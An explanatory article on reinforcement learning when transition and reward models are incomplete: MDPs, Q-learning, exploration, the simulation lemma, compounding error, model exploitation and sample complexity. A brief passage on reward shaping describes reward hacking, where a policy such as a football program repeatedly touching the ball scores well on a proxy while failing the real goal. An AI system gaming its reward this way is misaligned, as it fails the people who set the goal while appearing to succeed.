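# Reinforcement learning with incomplete transition and reward models, and the guardrails for learned policies

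## Decisions, models and the ways a model can be incomplete

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the consequences of its actions. After each action, the program receives a number, the reward, that scores what happened. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Engineers use the method to play games, control robots and adjust language models after their first training on text. It differs from supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct answer. A reward scores only the action the program took, so it does not show whether another action would have scored higher. The reward may also arrive long after the action that led to it.

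Designers usually lack two things: a full description of how actions change the world, and a full description of what people want. Consider a delivery robot at a fork between two corridors. The long corridor is safe, and a delivery through it earns 7. A delivery through the short one earns 10, but that corridor runs past a stairwell, and a robot that falls loses 100. If the probability of a fall is $p$, the short route is worth on average

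$$10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p.$$

That exceeds 7 only if $p$ is below 3/110, or about 2.7%. The short route is worth 8.9 at a fall probability of 1% and 4.5 at 5%. The choice is easy for anyone who knows $p$, but usually nobody does, and someone also has to choose the values 7, 10 and 100.

### The Markov decision process

The standard formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

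- a set of states $s$ (at the fork, delivered, fallen);
- a set of actions $a$ (take the long corridor, take the short one);
- a transition model $p(s'|s,a)$, the probability of each next state $s'$ after a given action in a given state;
- a reward model $R(s,a)$, the expected reward for each state and action;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

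"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The designer has to choose a state that makes this true. If worn brakes make a fall more likely, for example, the state has to include brake wear.

The discount factor $\gamma$ turns a stream of rewards into one total, the return: $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, which slightly favours reaching it sooner. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. In Murphy's example of a short row of cells with a goal at one end, setting $\gamma = 1$ gives every move in every cell the same value, so the values don't show which way to go. This happens because the goal stays within reach whatever the program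 does first.

The value of a state, $V_\pi(s)$, is the expected return from that state onward under a policy $\pi$. A close relative, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return after taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ from then on. For the best possible policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

The value of a state is the largest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of whatever comes next. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, treats this recursion as a central concept of the field because it reduces a question about the whole future to one about a single step. Nothing follows a delivery or a fall, so the value of the fork is the larger of 7 and $10 - 110p$.

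### Planning with a known model

Planning means computing the best policy from both models, without acting in the environment. The simplest method is value iteration. It starts from any guess at the values, computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for every state, uses the results as the new guess, and repeats. Murphy shows that each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 sweeps reduce that error to below 1% of its initial size.

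Large problems need approximations even when the models are perfect, because they have too many possible states for an exact solution. For example, a state made of ten variables with ten levels each has ten billion possible settings.

### Learning from experience

Without the models, a learner has to work from transitions, which are records of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. *Certainty Equivalence*, a set of lecture notes on the theory of learning from such data, distinguishes three ways of getting them. With a "generative model", such as a simulator that can start anywhere, the learner can query any state and action. In online learning, it has to collect data by acting, and it can choose each new policy based on the data from earlier ones. In offline learning, someone else has already collected the data, and the learner has no control over what they include.

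Q-learning is the classic way to use transitions without ever estimating a transition model. It keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ and, after each step, moves one entry part of the way towards a better-informed figure:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \big[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \big].$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets what fraction of the bracketed error is added to the entry. That error is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate.

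Suppose a loading bay sits one step before the fork, and let $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The current estimates are 5 for driving out of the bay, 7 for the long corridor and 8 for the short one. The robot drives to the fork and receives no reward. The better-informed figure is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the surprise is 7.2 − 5 = 2.2, and the estimate for leaving the bay rises from 5 to 5.22. The robot then takes the short corridor and falls, receiving a reward of −100. There is no next state to value, so the surprise is −100 − 8 = −108, and the estimate for the short corridor drops from 8 to −2.8.

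That single fall reverses the choice at the fork. If the true fall probability is 1%, the reversal is a mistake, because the short route's true value is 8.9. But a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value will never use the short corridor again, so it will never gather the evidence that would correct its estimate. This is the conflict between exploration, which means trying actions to learn about them, and exploitation, which means using the action that looks best so far.

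The simplest compromise, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. With ε at 10% and two actions, the robot still enters the short corridor on 5% of deliveries. Lifting the estimate from −2.8 back above 7 would take 14 safe trips in a row, or about 280 deliveries at that rate. Boltzmann exploration instead makes the odds depend on the estimates, so an action with a very low estimate is tried less often than one with an estimate close to the best. In a comparison by Murphy, two actions with estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 are chosen 45% and 55% of the time under a Boltzmann rule, against 5% and 95% under ε-greedy. With estimates of 7 and −2.8, the same rule would send the robot down the short corridor about once in 18,000 deliveries. This limits the robot's risk but is nearly useless for finding out that the estimate is wrong.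 A third method adds a bonus to the reward for actions that the robot has rarely tried.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning's value estimates converge to the optimal values in a finite MDP if every action is tried in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. This guarantee applies only in the limit, so the agent can fail any number of times while it is learning.

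The values that Q-learning converges to also don't account for exploration. Because of the "max" in the update, they describe a policy that always takes the best action, even while the robot is taking random steps. In a well-known grid exercise, each move earns a reward of −1, stepping off a cliff earns −100, and one action in ten is random. Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and random steps occasionally send the agent over. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of the action that the exploring policy takes next. It learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training.

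Other model-free methods adjust the policy directly, in whatever direction seems to raise the expected return. The model-based alternative is to count, then plan. *Certainty Equivalence* gives the basic estimator:

$$\hat{p}(s'|s,a) = \frac{\text{number of times } a \text{ in } s \text{ led to } s'}{\text{number of times the data contain } a \text{ in } s}.$$

With 4 falls in 200 trips through the short corridor, the estimate of $p$ is 2%. With that estimate, the planner values the short route at 7.8 and selects it. The estimate weights all 200 trips equally, whereas Q-learning with a fixed step size weights recent trips more, so a fall last week affects its values much more than a fall last year. The estimated model can also be reused when the rewards change. If the price of a robot doubles and the penalty for a fall rises to 200, the planner can immediately recompute the short route's value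 as 5.8, and the robot should switch routes. A Q-learner's estimates change only after it receives the new penalty, which here requires more falls.

Murphy says the main attraction of model-based learning is that it needs fewer real interactions. However, the resulting policy depends on the model. *Certainty Equivalence* splits the policy's shortfall into an estimation error, which comes from the model, and a planning error, which comes from imperfect optimisation within it. More computing reduces only the planning error.

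### Where a transition model falls short

People use "incomplete" to describe quite different problems with a model. The distinction matters because collecting more data fixes only some of them.

The transition model may be unknown. If nobody has driven the short corridor, there is no count from which to estimate the fall probability $p$. The designer can still keep a probability distribution over the possible values of $p$, which Murphy calls a belief state, and update it after each trip. Suppose the designer starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ safe trips, the average of the updated distribution is $1/(n+2)$. It takes 35 safe trips before that average drops below the 2.7% threshold and the short corridor looks like the better choice.

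Estimates from too little data are a separate problem, though there is no sharp line between the two. After 20 trips without a fall, the counting estimator gives a fall probability of zero. If the true probability is 5%, 20 trips without a fall still happen 36% of the time, so the zero is weak evidence of safety. This error is statistical and shrinks with more trips.

A misspecified model cannot match the real system however much data it is fitted to, often because its state leaves out a variable that matters. Suppose the floor is wet one day in ten, the probability of a fall is 10% on wet days and 1% on dry ones, and the robot has no sensor for water. Even a million trips would only bring its estimate closer to the average of 1.9%, which is not the true probability on any day. Because 1.9% is under the threshold, the planner picks the short corridor every day, even though that route is worth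 −1 on wet days.

A model can include every relevant variable and still make wrong predictions if its form doesn't fit the relationship between them. For example, braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a straight line fitted to braking distance against speed will be inaccurate at some speeds.

When the agent can't observe something relevant, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The policy then has to act on the history of observations, since one camera image of a door could come from several places in a building. Only small POMDPs can be solved exactly. Murphy lists the usual substitutes for an exact solution, which are to give the policy the last few observations together or to use a neural network with a memory. Either might help the robot infer a wet floor from wheel slip a few metres back, but not if nothing the robot senses varies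 with the water.

Drift is a change in the real system after the model is fitted. Suppose 1,000 trips produce 10 falls, giving an accurate estimate of 1%. Then the cleaners switch to a new polish, and the probability of a fall rises to 5%. Another 100 trips add 5 falls on average, which brings the pooled estimate to 15 in 1,100, or 1.4%, still well on the wrong side of the threshold. Discarding old data makes the estimate respond faster but brings back the problem of small samples.

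A policy tends to run into drift for the worse, but it may never encounter drift for the better. If the robot has settled on the long corridor and someone puts a barrier across the stairwell, no delivery will reveal the barrier. A standard maze experiment has this structure. After 3,000 steps, a shortcut opened while the old path stayed clear. A program that planned with its own learned model kept to the old path, but a version with a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time found the shortcut.

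These conditions can look alike from the outside. Three falls in a week might be due to bad luck, a wet floor or new polish, and we cannot tell which from the number of falls alone.

### Where a reward model falls short

The MDP framework assumes that a single number, added up over time, can express the goal, and somebody has to supply that number. Murphy notes that whether the assumption is true depends on what one means by a goal.

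Sometimes the reward is missing because nobody has written down what makes a performance good, even though people can do the task. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from people's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Usually, many explanations fit the same behaviour. A porter who always takes the long corridor might be avoiding a 5% chance of a fall with a penalty of 100 on a shorter route, or a 1% chance of a fall with a penalty of 1,000, or might like the view. Without a transition model, nobody can tell from the porter's route which explanation is right.

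A reward can also be correct but sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. If a delivery needs 20 correct left-or-right turns and the only reward comes at the end, random driving succeeds about once in a million attempts, and until then the learner has nothing to learn from. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping, but this can change which policy is best. In Murphy's example, a football-playing program gets a small reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly without trying to win. A safe form of shaping gives each state a score $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step. The program loses whatever it gained by moving to a higher-scoring state when it returns, so going back and forth gains nothing and the best policy stays the same.

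Most hand-written rewards are proxies, which are optimised in place of the goal they stand for. The −100 at the stairwell is someone's estimate of how bad it is to break the robot. If the real harm, counting the person at the bottom of the stairs, is nearer 300, the short corridor is worth taking only when $p$ is below about 1%. A robot that correctly estimates $p$ at 2% would then wrongly take the short corridor, even though its transition model is correct. A policy may also score well on the proxy in a way that fails the goal, which researchers call reward hacking.

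The remaining option is to learn the reward model from people. Raters compare pairs of outcomes, and a program fits a reward model that reproduces their choices. Developers can also train a reward model on video paired with text. Murphy describes one for the game Minecraft, called MineCLIP, which takes the last several frames and a written goal, such as shearing a sheep for wool, and scores how well they match. It needs several frames because a single frame often doesn't show whether the agent has done the task.

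A learned reward model is an estimate, so it can go wrong in the same ways as a transition model. The raters may have seen too few falls to judge how bad they are, or watched footage that did not show the damage. Their preferences may also have changed since they gave their ratings.

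## How errors in the transition model turn into bad decisions

Suppose a simulator sets the probability of a fall in the short corridor at 1% when it is really 5%. A planner that uses the simulator calculates an average reward of 8.9 per trip through that corridor, so it sends the robot that way. The true average is 4.5. The long corridor would have averaged 7, so the error lowers the average reward by 2.5 per trip.

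An error in the model does harm only when it changes a decision. If the real probability were 2%, the simulator's figure would still be half the true one, but the short corridor would be the better choice, so the error would do no harm. In problems with many steps, however, small errors can add up.

### The simulation lemma

The standard result on how far they add up is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It takes a single policy and compares its value in the real system with its value in the model. Assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the predicted reward. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest error in the next-state probabilities, measured in L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. In the corridor, the simulator's probability of a fall is 4 points too low and its probability of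 a safe arrival is 4 points too high, so the L1 distance is 0.08. If $\hat{V}_\pi$ is the value in the model, the lemma states that

$$|V_\pi(s) - \hat{V}_\pi(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof follows the Bellman equation one step at a time. In one step, the model's reward can be off by up to $\epsilon_R$, and the model can put up to $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability on the wrong next states. We divide by 2 because L1 distance counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. No state has a value above $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the misplaced probability changes the value by at most $\gamma\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))$. The same one-step error can occur at every later step, discounted by $\gamma$ each time, so the total error is at most the one-step error divided by $1-\gamma$.

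With $\gamma = 0.99$, values range from 0 to 100. If there is no reward error and $\epsilon_T = 0.02$, the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability per step, so the one-step error is at most 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99. Dividing by $1 - \gamma = 0.01$ guarantees only that the model's value is within 99 of the true value, which is nearly useless because the two can't differ by more than 100 anyway.

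Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the old proof overcounts. It adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, as if none had gone astray before. After 150 steps that comes to 150% of the probability, which is more than there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, which is the share of the probability that the model and the real system place on the same states. In the example, at least 99% of the overlap survives each step. After 100 steps at least 37% is left, whereas the old count has used up everything. They then assume the worst about the rest, namely that it earns 1 at every step in one system and 0 in the other. The result is

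$$|V_\pi(s) - \hat{V}_\pi(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

For the example, this gives 100 − 50.25, or about 50. No general bound can be lower, because a simple case reaches it. A machine that earns 1 every day and never breaks down is worth 100. If it has a 1% chance each day of stopping for good in the model, its value there is only 50.25. The error has the same effect as a lower discount factor, so it matters less when the future counts for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it would change the value by at most 0.83 out of 10.

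These bounds apply to evaluating one policy. A planner compares policies, and its loss can be twice the evaluation error, because the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the one the planner picks. Suppose two routes are worth 7 and 5.2, but the model's estimates are 6 and 6.1. Neither estimate is off by more than 1, but the planner takes the worse route and loses 1.8. The loss can't exceed 2, since the planner picks a route only if its estimated value is at least as high as the other's. In the example with $\gamma = 0.99$, doubling the tight bound gives 99.5 out of 100, so the guarantee for planning is again close to worthless.

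### Compounding error

Many learned models predict a specific next state, such as an image or a set of joint angles, and use that prediction as the input for the next step. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Misra and colleagues, 2019) points out that two errors then interact. The model is imperfect, and from the second step onward its input is wrong too. The input may even be a "fake" state that can't occur in reality, so the training data contain nothing like it.

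*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) gives an example from Shooter, a simple game in which a spaceship fires at three targets with moving bullseyes. The model receives only the current image, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving, but it can predict everything else perfectly. Talvitie ran the model with the lowest possible one-step error on its own predictions. It drew a bullseye in the wrong place, made further mistakes when it received that image as input, and within a few steps the targets in its predicted images were falling apart. The model was useless for planning because it predicted that there would soon be no targets left to hit.

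Larger models still have this problem. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a learned model, replayed 100-step action sequences through several models. One comparison model began to deviate substantially at step 50 in several sequences. By step 100, its predictions were badly corrupted in all three sequences from the longest tasks. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the problem as especially acute when objects touch, because their motion can change abruptly.

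Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, doubts that error accumulation itself is the problem. In theory, errors accumulate no faster in model-based learning than in most model-free methods, and in planning they often accumulate more slowly. Jiang suspects that the problem is how developers measure one-step error. The simulation lemma requires accurate probabilities, but developers often train a model to output a single state that is close to the observed one, for example pixel by pixel. That is good enough if nearby states have similar values, but at the edge of a stairwell, a two-centimetre difference in a robot's position can change its reward from 10 to −100.

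### Model exploitation

Planning makes these errors more harmful because an optimiser tends to select policies that the model overvalues, a problem called model exploitation. Suppose a building has ten short corridors, each with a real fall probability of 5% and 20 recorded trips. Each corridor has a 36% chance of showing no falls, so there is a 99% chance that at least one shows none. The planner picks that corridor and predicts an average reward of 10 per trip, but the actual average is 4.5. Each estimate is reasonable given 20 trips, but choosing the highest of the ten almost guarantees a serious overestimate. Adding more corridors makes an overestimate more likely.

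*RENEW* (2026), which proposes using preference data to repair learned models, describes model exploitation as the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from reality. The simulator that puts $p$ at 1% fits this definition because it wrongly ranks the short corridor above the long one.

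*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that when the planner can choose among all policies that give a probability for each action, a model avoids ranking a worse policy above a better one only if it ranks every policy exactly as reality does or values all of them equally. A coarse model that treats only some unequal policies as equal will therefore reverse at least one other pair. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent these reversals.

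The theorem doesn't show that the reversals are large, and tiny ones hardly matter. The paper therefore uses Lobel and Parr's bound to calculate a "safe horizon", the largest value of $1/(1-\gamma)$ (roughly the number of steps the planner looks ahead) at which no reversal can exceed a chosen tolerance in both the model and reality. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the model misplaces 1% of the probability per step and the tolerance is 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A rougher rule is $\sqrt{\text{tolerance}/\text{error}}$, which gives 10 here. Planning 100 steps ahead with the same tolerance would require an error of about 0.01%.

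### Ways to limit the damage

One remedy is to use the model only for short predictions. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO). MBPO starts from states that the robot has visited and uses the model to predict a few steps from each, rather than a whole episode. These predicted sequences, called rollouts, become extra training data for a model-free learner.

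MBPO also uses an ensemble, a set of models trained on different random samples of the same data, and picks one at random for each predicted step. The models tend to disagree where data are scarce, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit one model's mistake.

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on simulated robots. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC, a strong model-free method, after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the model rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. The model's predicted returns for the trained Hopper policy closely tracked the real ones, which suggests little exploitation of the model's errors.

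Taken literally, their initial theoretical bound implied that the best rollout length was zero, which means not using the model at all. They could justify short rollouts only after measuring how well the model predicted the results of new policies.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) also plans only a short way ahead and replans after every step. Its predicted returns were close to its actual returns on the one task where the paper compares them.

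Ensembles don't help when all the models make the same mistake. If 20 recorded trips contain no falls, every random sample of those trips contains none, so every counting model in the ensemble would estimate the probability of a fall as zero. If the robot has no sensor for water, no model in the ensemble can account for a wet floor.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) challenges the advice to keep rollouts short. Its method, NEUBAY, learns from recorded data and routinely uses rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. A short rollout ends with a learned estimate of all later reward, and this estimate tends to be too high for actions missing from the data. A longer rollout relies less on that estimate. To limit compounding error, NEUBAY stops a rollout when the predictions of its 100 models differ more than they do anywhere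 in the recorded data.

On 12 simulated walking and running datasets, NEUBAY scored 80.1 on average. Its score fell to 22.5 with a stricter limit on disagreement, which ended rollouts sooner, and to 65.9 with 5 models instead of 100. The best competing method scored 83.6, and NEUBAY did poorly on many datasets that covered only a narrow range of behaviour. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which is common in such comparisons but impossible for someone with only recorded data.

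These results don't really contradict MBPO's, because Janner and colleagues fixed the length of their rollouts in advance, while NEUBAY continues a rollout only where the model seems reliable. If the designer can estimate the model's accuracy well, it is probably better to limit rollouts by that accuracy than by a set number of steps.

Asadi and colleagues train a separate model for each number of steps ahead. Each model takes the real current state and the whole sequence of actions as input, so predicted states are used only to choose the next action and are never fed back into a model. In their bound on the value error, the main term for a prediction $H$ steps ahead shrinks from a multiple of $H(H-1)/2$ to the same multiple of $H-1$. At eight steps, the factor falls from 28 to 7. On three standard control tasks, the multi-step model matched or beat the one-step model, and the total running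 time less than doubled.

Talvitie's remedy is to train a one-step model on its own outputs. The model and the environment run side by side with the same actions, and the model learns to predict the real next state from its own mistaken prediction of the current state. In Shooter, a model trained this way can still misplace the bullseyes but recover afterwards, so the targets stay intact. Talvitie proved that this training objective is more closely tied to planning performance than ordinary one-step error is, if the environment is deterministic and the actions in the rollout don't depend on the state.

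The method can fail when chance is involved. Suppose a coin lands heads in the environment and tails in the model's rollout. Both outcomes are legitimate, but the method would train the model to predict that a coin lying tails up will next show heads.

Other remedies are to train the policy in a simulator whose settings vary at random (domain randomisation) or to plan for the worst plausible model (robust planning).

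### When better predictions give worse decisions

Most of these methods try to make predictions more accurate, but choosing the model with the smaller average error can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the real probability of a fall is 5%. A model that puts it at 20% is off by 15 points, but it leads the planner to the long corridor, which is the right choice. A model that puts it at 2% is off by only 3 points, but it leads the planner to the wrong choice, which loses 2.5 in reward per trip.

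In *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023) construct a case in which only one state really matters. A model that is wrong only in that state has lower prediction error than a model that is right only there, but it leads to the wrong decision. They propose comparing the values of the predicted and observed next states, so that a model isn't penalized for confusing two equally good states.

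Some developers go further and train a model only to predict rewards. Jiang shows how this can go wrong in a two-step problem. The first action leads to state A or state C with equal probability. In A, going left earns 1 and going right earns 0, and in C the rewards are reversed. A policy that chooses its action based on the state can therefore always earn 1. In a false model, the first action always leads to a state B, where both actions earn ½. On data from random actions, the false model has an average squared error of ¼. The true model has an error of ½, because the state it samples matches the real one only half the time. Training would therefore favour the false model, which values the best policy at ½ instead of 1.

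Vemula and colleagues also show that a model needs to be accurate both in the states that the learned policy visits and in those that the best policy would visit. The robot's trips provide data about the route it takes, but if a different route is best, they may provide no data about it.

### Drift that the current policy cannot reveal

Suppose workers repair the short corridor, and the chance of a fall there drops from 5% to zero. A robot that has settled on the long corridor could now earn 10 per delivery, but it keeps earning 7, even if the designer refits the simulator every night.

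*Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for businesses that run many similar units, such as shops. If a shop places its usual order and sells out, the retailer doesn't learn whether a larger order would have sold too. When a model estimates each action separately, refitting it never updates the estimates for actions that nobody tries. Parikh and colleagues call this lock-in.

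The loss from lock-in can grow with the square of time. In one example, the payoff of the action in use stays constant, while the payoff of the other action rises by a fixed amount $D$ each period it goes unused. Once the second action's payoff exceeds the first's, staying with the first for another $n$ periods loses at least about $Dn^2/4$ compared with the best schedule of actions. If $D$ is 0.01, the loss is at least about 2,500 after 1,000 periods and 10,000 after 2,000.

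Data from the current policy can sometimes reveal a change in states the policy doesn't visit, if the same cause also affects states it does visit. If a new polish makes both corridors slippery, wheel slip in the long corridor is evidence that the short one is slippery too. Without such a link, someone has to try the other action to find out, and if nothing has changed, trying it earns less reward than following the current policy.

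For example, the robot could test the short corridor until it either falls once or completes 59 safe trips. With this test, it would mistake an unrepaired corridor for a repaired one about 5% of the time. If the corridor is unrepaired, the test takes 19 trips on average and reduces the total reward by about 48. A repair would increase the reward for every later delivery by 3, so the test is worthwhile if a repair is reasonably likely and many deliveries remain.

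Parikh and colleagues compare four strategies:

- Never refit: keep using the policy that was best in the original simulator.
- Passive adaptation: refit the simulator regularly, but only with data from the current policy.
- Continuous exploration: let any unit try actions that the simulator doesn't recommend, at any time.
- Experimentation: assign such actions at random to a sample of units, for a period fixed in advance.

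The four strategies can be described as setting different limits on the loss, as calculated in the simulator, from trying actions that the simulator doesn't recommend. The limit is zero for the strategies that never try such actions and finite for experimentation, while exploration has no limit. The real loss can exceed the limit if the simulator is wrong about the actions being tested. A low limit also reduces the chance of detecting a hidden change.

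In a simulation of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days, with six possible order sizes, no strategy improved on never refitting by more than about 3% when unsold stock was cheap. When unsold stock was expensive and demand changed at only a few machines, passive adaptation did best where the change was hidden. It gained 12% to 18% at all but the slowest speed of change, while continuous exploration did worse than never refitting.

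Experiments were most useful when unsold stock was expensive and a hidden rise in demand affected many machines. Their median gain over never refitting was 72%, compared with 51% for passive adaptation, 50% for Thompson sampling and 35% for the other exploration method. Thompson sampling, which draws a random version of the model and acts as if it were true, beat the experiments when demand changed most slowly.

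When demand had not changed, however, and stock was expensive, experiments usually reduced total value by about 2% compared with passive adaptation. Thompson sampling produced 87% to 96% less value than never refitting, and the other exploration method produced 16% to 30% less. Parikh and colleagues tested each exploration method with only one set of settings, so better tuning might reduce those losses. The main results also use expected sales instead of random ones. The advantage of experiments was smaller in small fleets and when the change in demand kept reversing.

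Although the simulator was out of date, it was useful for deciding whether to run an experiment and for estimating its cost. It was less useful for choosing between experiments. When the change was widespread and mistakes were expensive, picking experiments at random worked about as well as picking the ones with the highest simulated gain from the same list.

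## How much experience learning takes

A method that learns from experience is practical only if it learns before the time or money runs out. Researchers measure the cost in two ways. Sample complexity is the number of transitions or episodes a learner needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose value is within a chosen error $e$ of the best. Regret is the total reward the learner gives up along the way. Over $K$ episodes, it is

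$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[ V^*(s_k) - V_{\pi_k}(s_k) \big],$$

where $s_k$ is the starting state of episode $k$ and $\pi_k$ is the policy the learner used in it.

After its early fall, the ε-greedy robot needed about 280 deliveries to correct its estimate for the short corridor. It made about 266 of them through the long corridor, each worth 7 instead of 8.9, so the regret was about 505.

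Low regret implies low sample complexity. If the average regret per episode is $e$, a policy picked at random from those the learner used falls short of the optimal policy by $e$ on average. The reverse isn't true, since a learner can incur high regret while exploring for 1,000 episodes and still end up with an excellent policy.

Neither measure includes computing time. A method can be very sample-efficient but slow, because one way to learn more from each transition is to do more computation on it.

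### With a simulator that can start anywhere

The amount of experience needed also depends on how the learner gets its data. If it learns from a single stream of real experience rather than from a generative model, which can be sampled at any state, it has to reach a state before it can try actions there.

If a wrong turn ends the attempt, random driving from the entrance completes the 20-turn delivery about once in a million attempts. With a simulator that can start at any junction, a learner can find the whole route in at most 40 queries, one for each turn at each junction.

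For the simulator, theorists know the worst-case cost almost exactly. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the number of transitions needed is, apart from constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{S A}{(1-\gamma)^3 e^2}.$$

Jamieson's lecture slides, *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, show that counting transitions and then planning needs no more than this many samples, and that there is a family of hard problems on which no algorithm can always succeed with fewer. A rate with both properties is called minimax optimal.

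The factor $SA$ appears because a table treats each state-action pair separately. A trip through one corridor gives no information about another, so each pair needs its own samples.

The number of samples needed to find a good policy grows with $S$, not $S^2$, even though the transition model contains $S^2A$ probabilities. Estimating all of them well enough to estimate the value of every possible policy would take a number of samples proportional to $S^2A$, but finding one good policy takes far fewer. For each state and action, the planner needs only the average value of the next state under the best policy. Estimating an average takes about as many samples whether there are ten possible next states or ten thousand.

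The factor $1/e^2$ arises because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

The cube comes from the horizon, $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of steps that matter. Values can be as high as $H$, so with $n$ samples per pair, the estimated average can be off by about $H/\sqrt{n}$. If that error recurs over $H$ steps, it adds up to $H^2/\sqrt{n}$. Keeping the total below $e$ then takes $H^4/e^2$ samples per pair.

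That calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes every step is as unpredictable as possible. The total return also lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most about $H^2$. This variance is the sum of the contributions from the $H$ individual steps, which therefore average at most about $H$ each. The typical error per step is then $\sqrt{H/n}$ and the total error is $H\sqrt{H/n}$, so $H^3/e^2$ samples per pair are enough.

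A problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 state-action pairs. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 1, which is 1% of the highest possible value, each pair needs $100^3 = 1$ million samples. That makes $10^{10}$ transitions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A robot that makes ten transitions a second would take about 32 years to collect them.

For the same relative accuracy, a horizon ten times as long takes only ten times as much data, even though the formula cubes the horizon, because a longer horizon also raises the highest possible value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that value is 10, so an error of 1% is 0.1, and the formula gives $10^9$ transitions.

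*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2020) analyzes the amount of computation separately. Value iteration needs roughly $H$ sweeps through the data, or about $10^{12}$ operations in this example. A processor that does a billion operations per second would finish in under 20 minutes, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In this example, collecting the data is a far greater burden than processing it.

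### With a single stream of experience

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, answered the same question for a learner that has to explore. In their setting, each episode lasts $H$ steps, and the transition probabilities can differ from one step to the next. Apart from logarithms, the regret of their algorithm is at most on the order of

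$$\min\big\{\sqrt{SAH^3K},\; HK\big\},$$

which matches the known lower bound for any number of episodes. Dividing by $K$ shows that the average shortfall drops to $e$ after about $SAH^3/e^2$ episodes.

With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and an error of 1, that is $10^{10}$ episodes, or $10^{12}$ transitions. For the first million episodes, the smaller term is $HK$, the most any learner could lose, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

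The total is 100 times the earlier figure because each of the 100 steps now has its own set of transition probabilities to learn. Learning from a simulator would also take $10^{12}$ transitions in this setting, so when the state space is small enough for a table, having to explore doesn't change the worst-case rate. The online guarantee is weaker, though, in that it covers only the average value from the usual starting states, so states that are hard to reach barely affect it.

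The algorithm can do this because it doesn't explore at random. It follows a principle called optimism under uncertainty:

1. Count transitions and estimate the model.
2. Work backwards from the last step with the Bellman equation, adding a bonus to the value of each action. The bonus is larger for actions with fewer visits.
3. Follow the policy that looks best under these inflated values.
4. Recompute the values whenever the number of visits to some state and action at a given step reaches a power of two.

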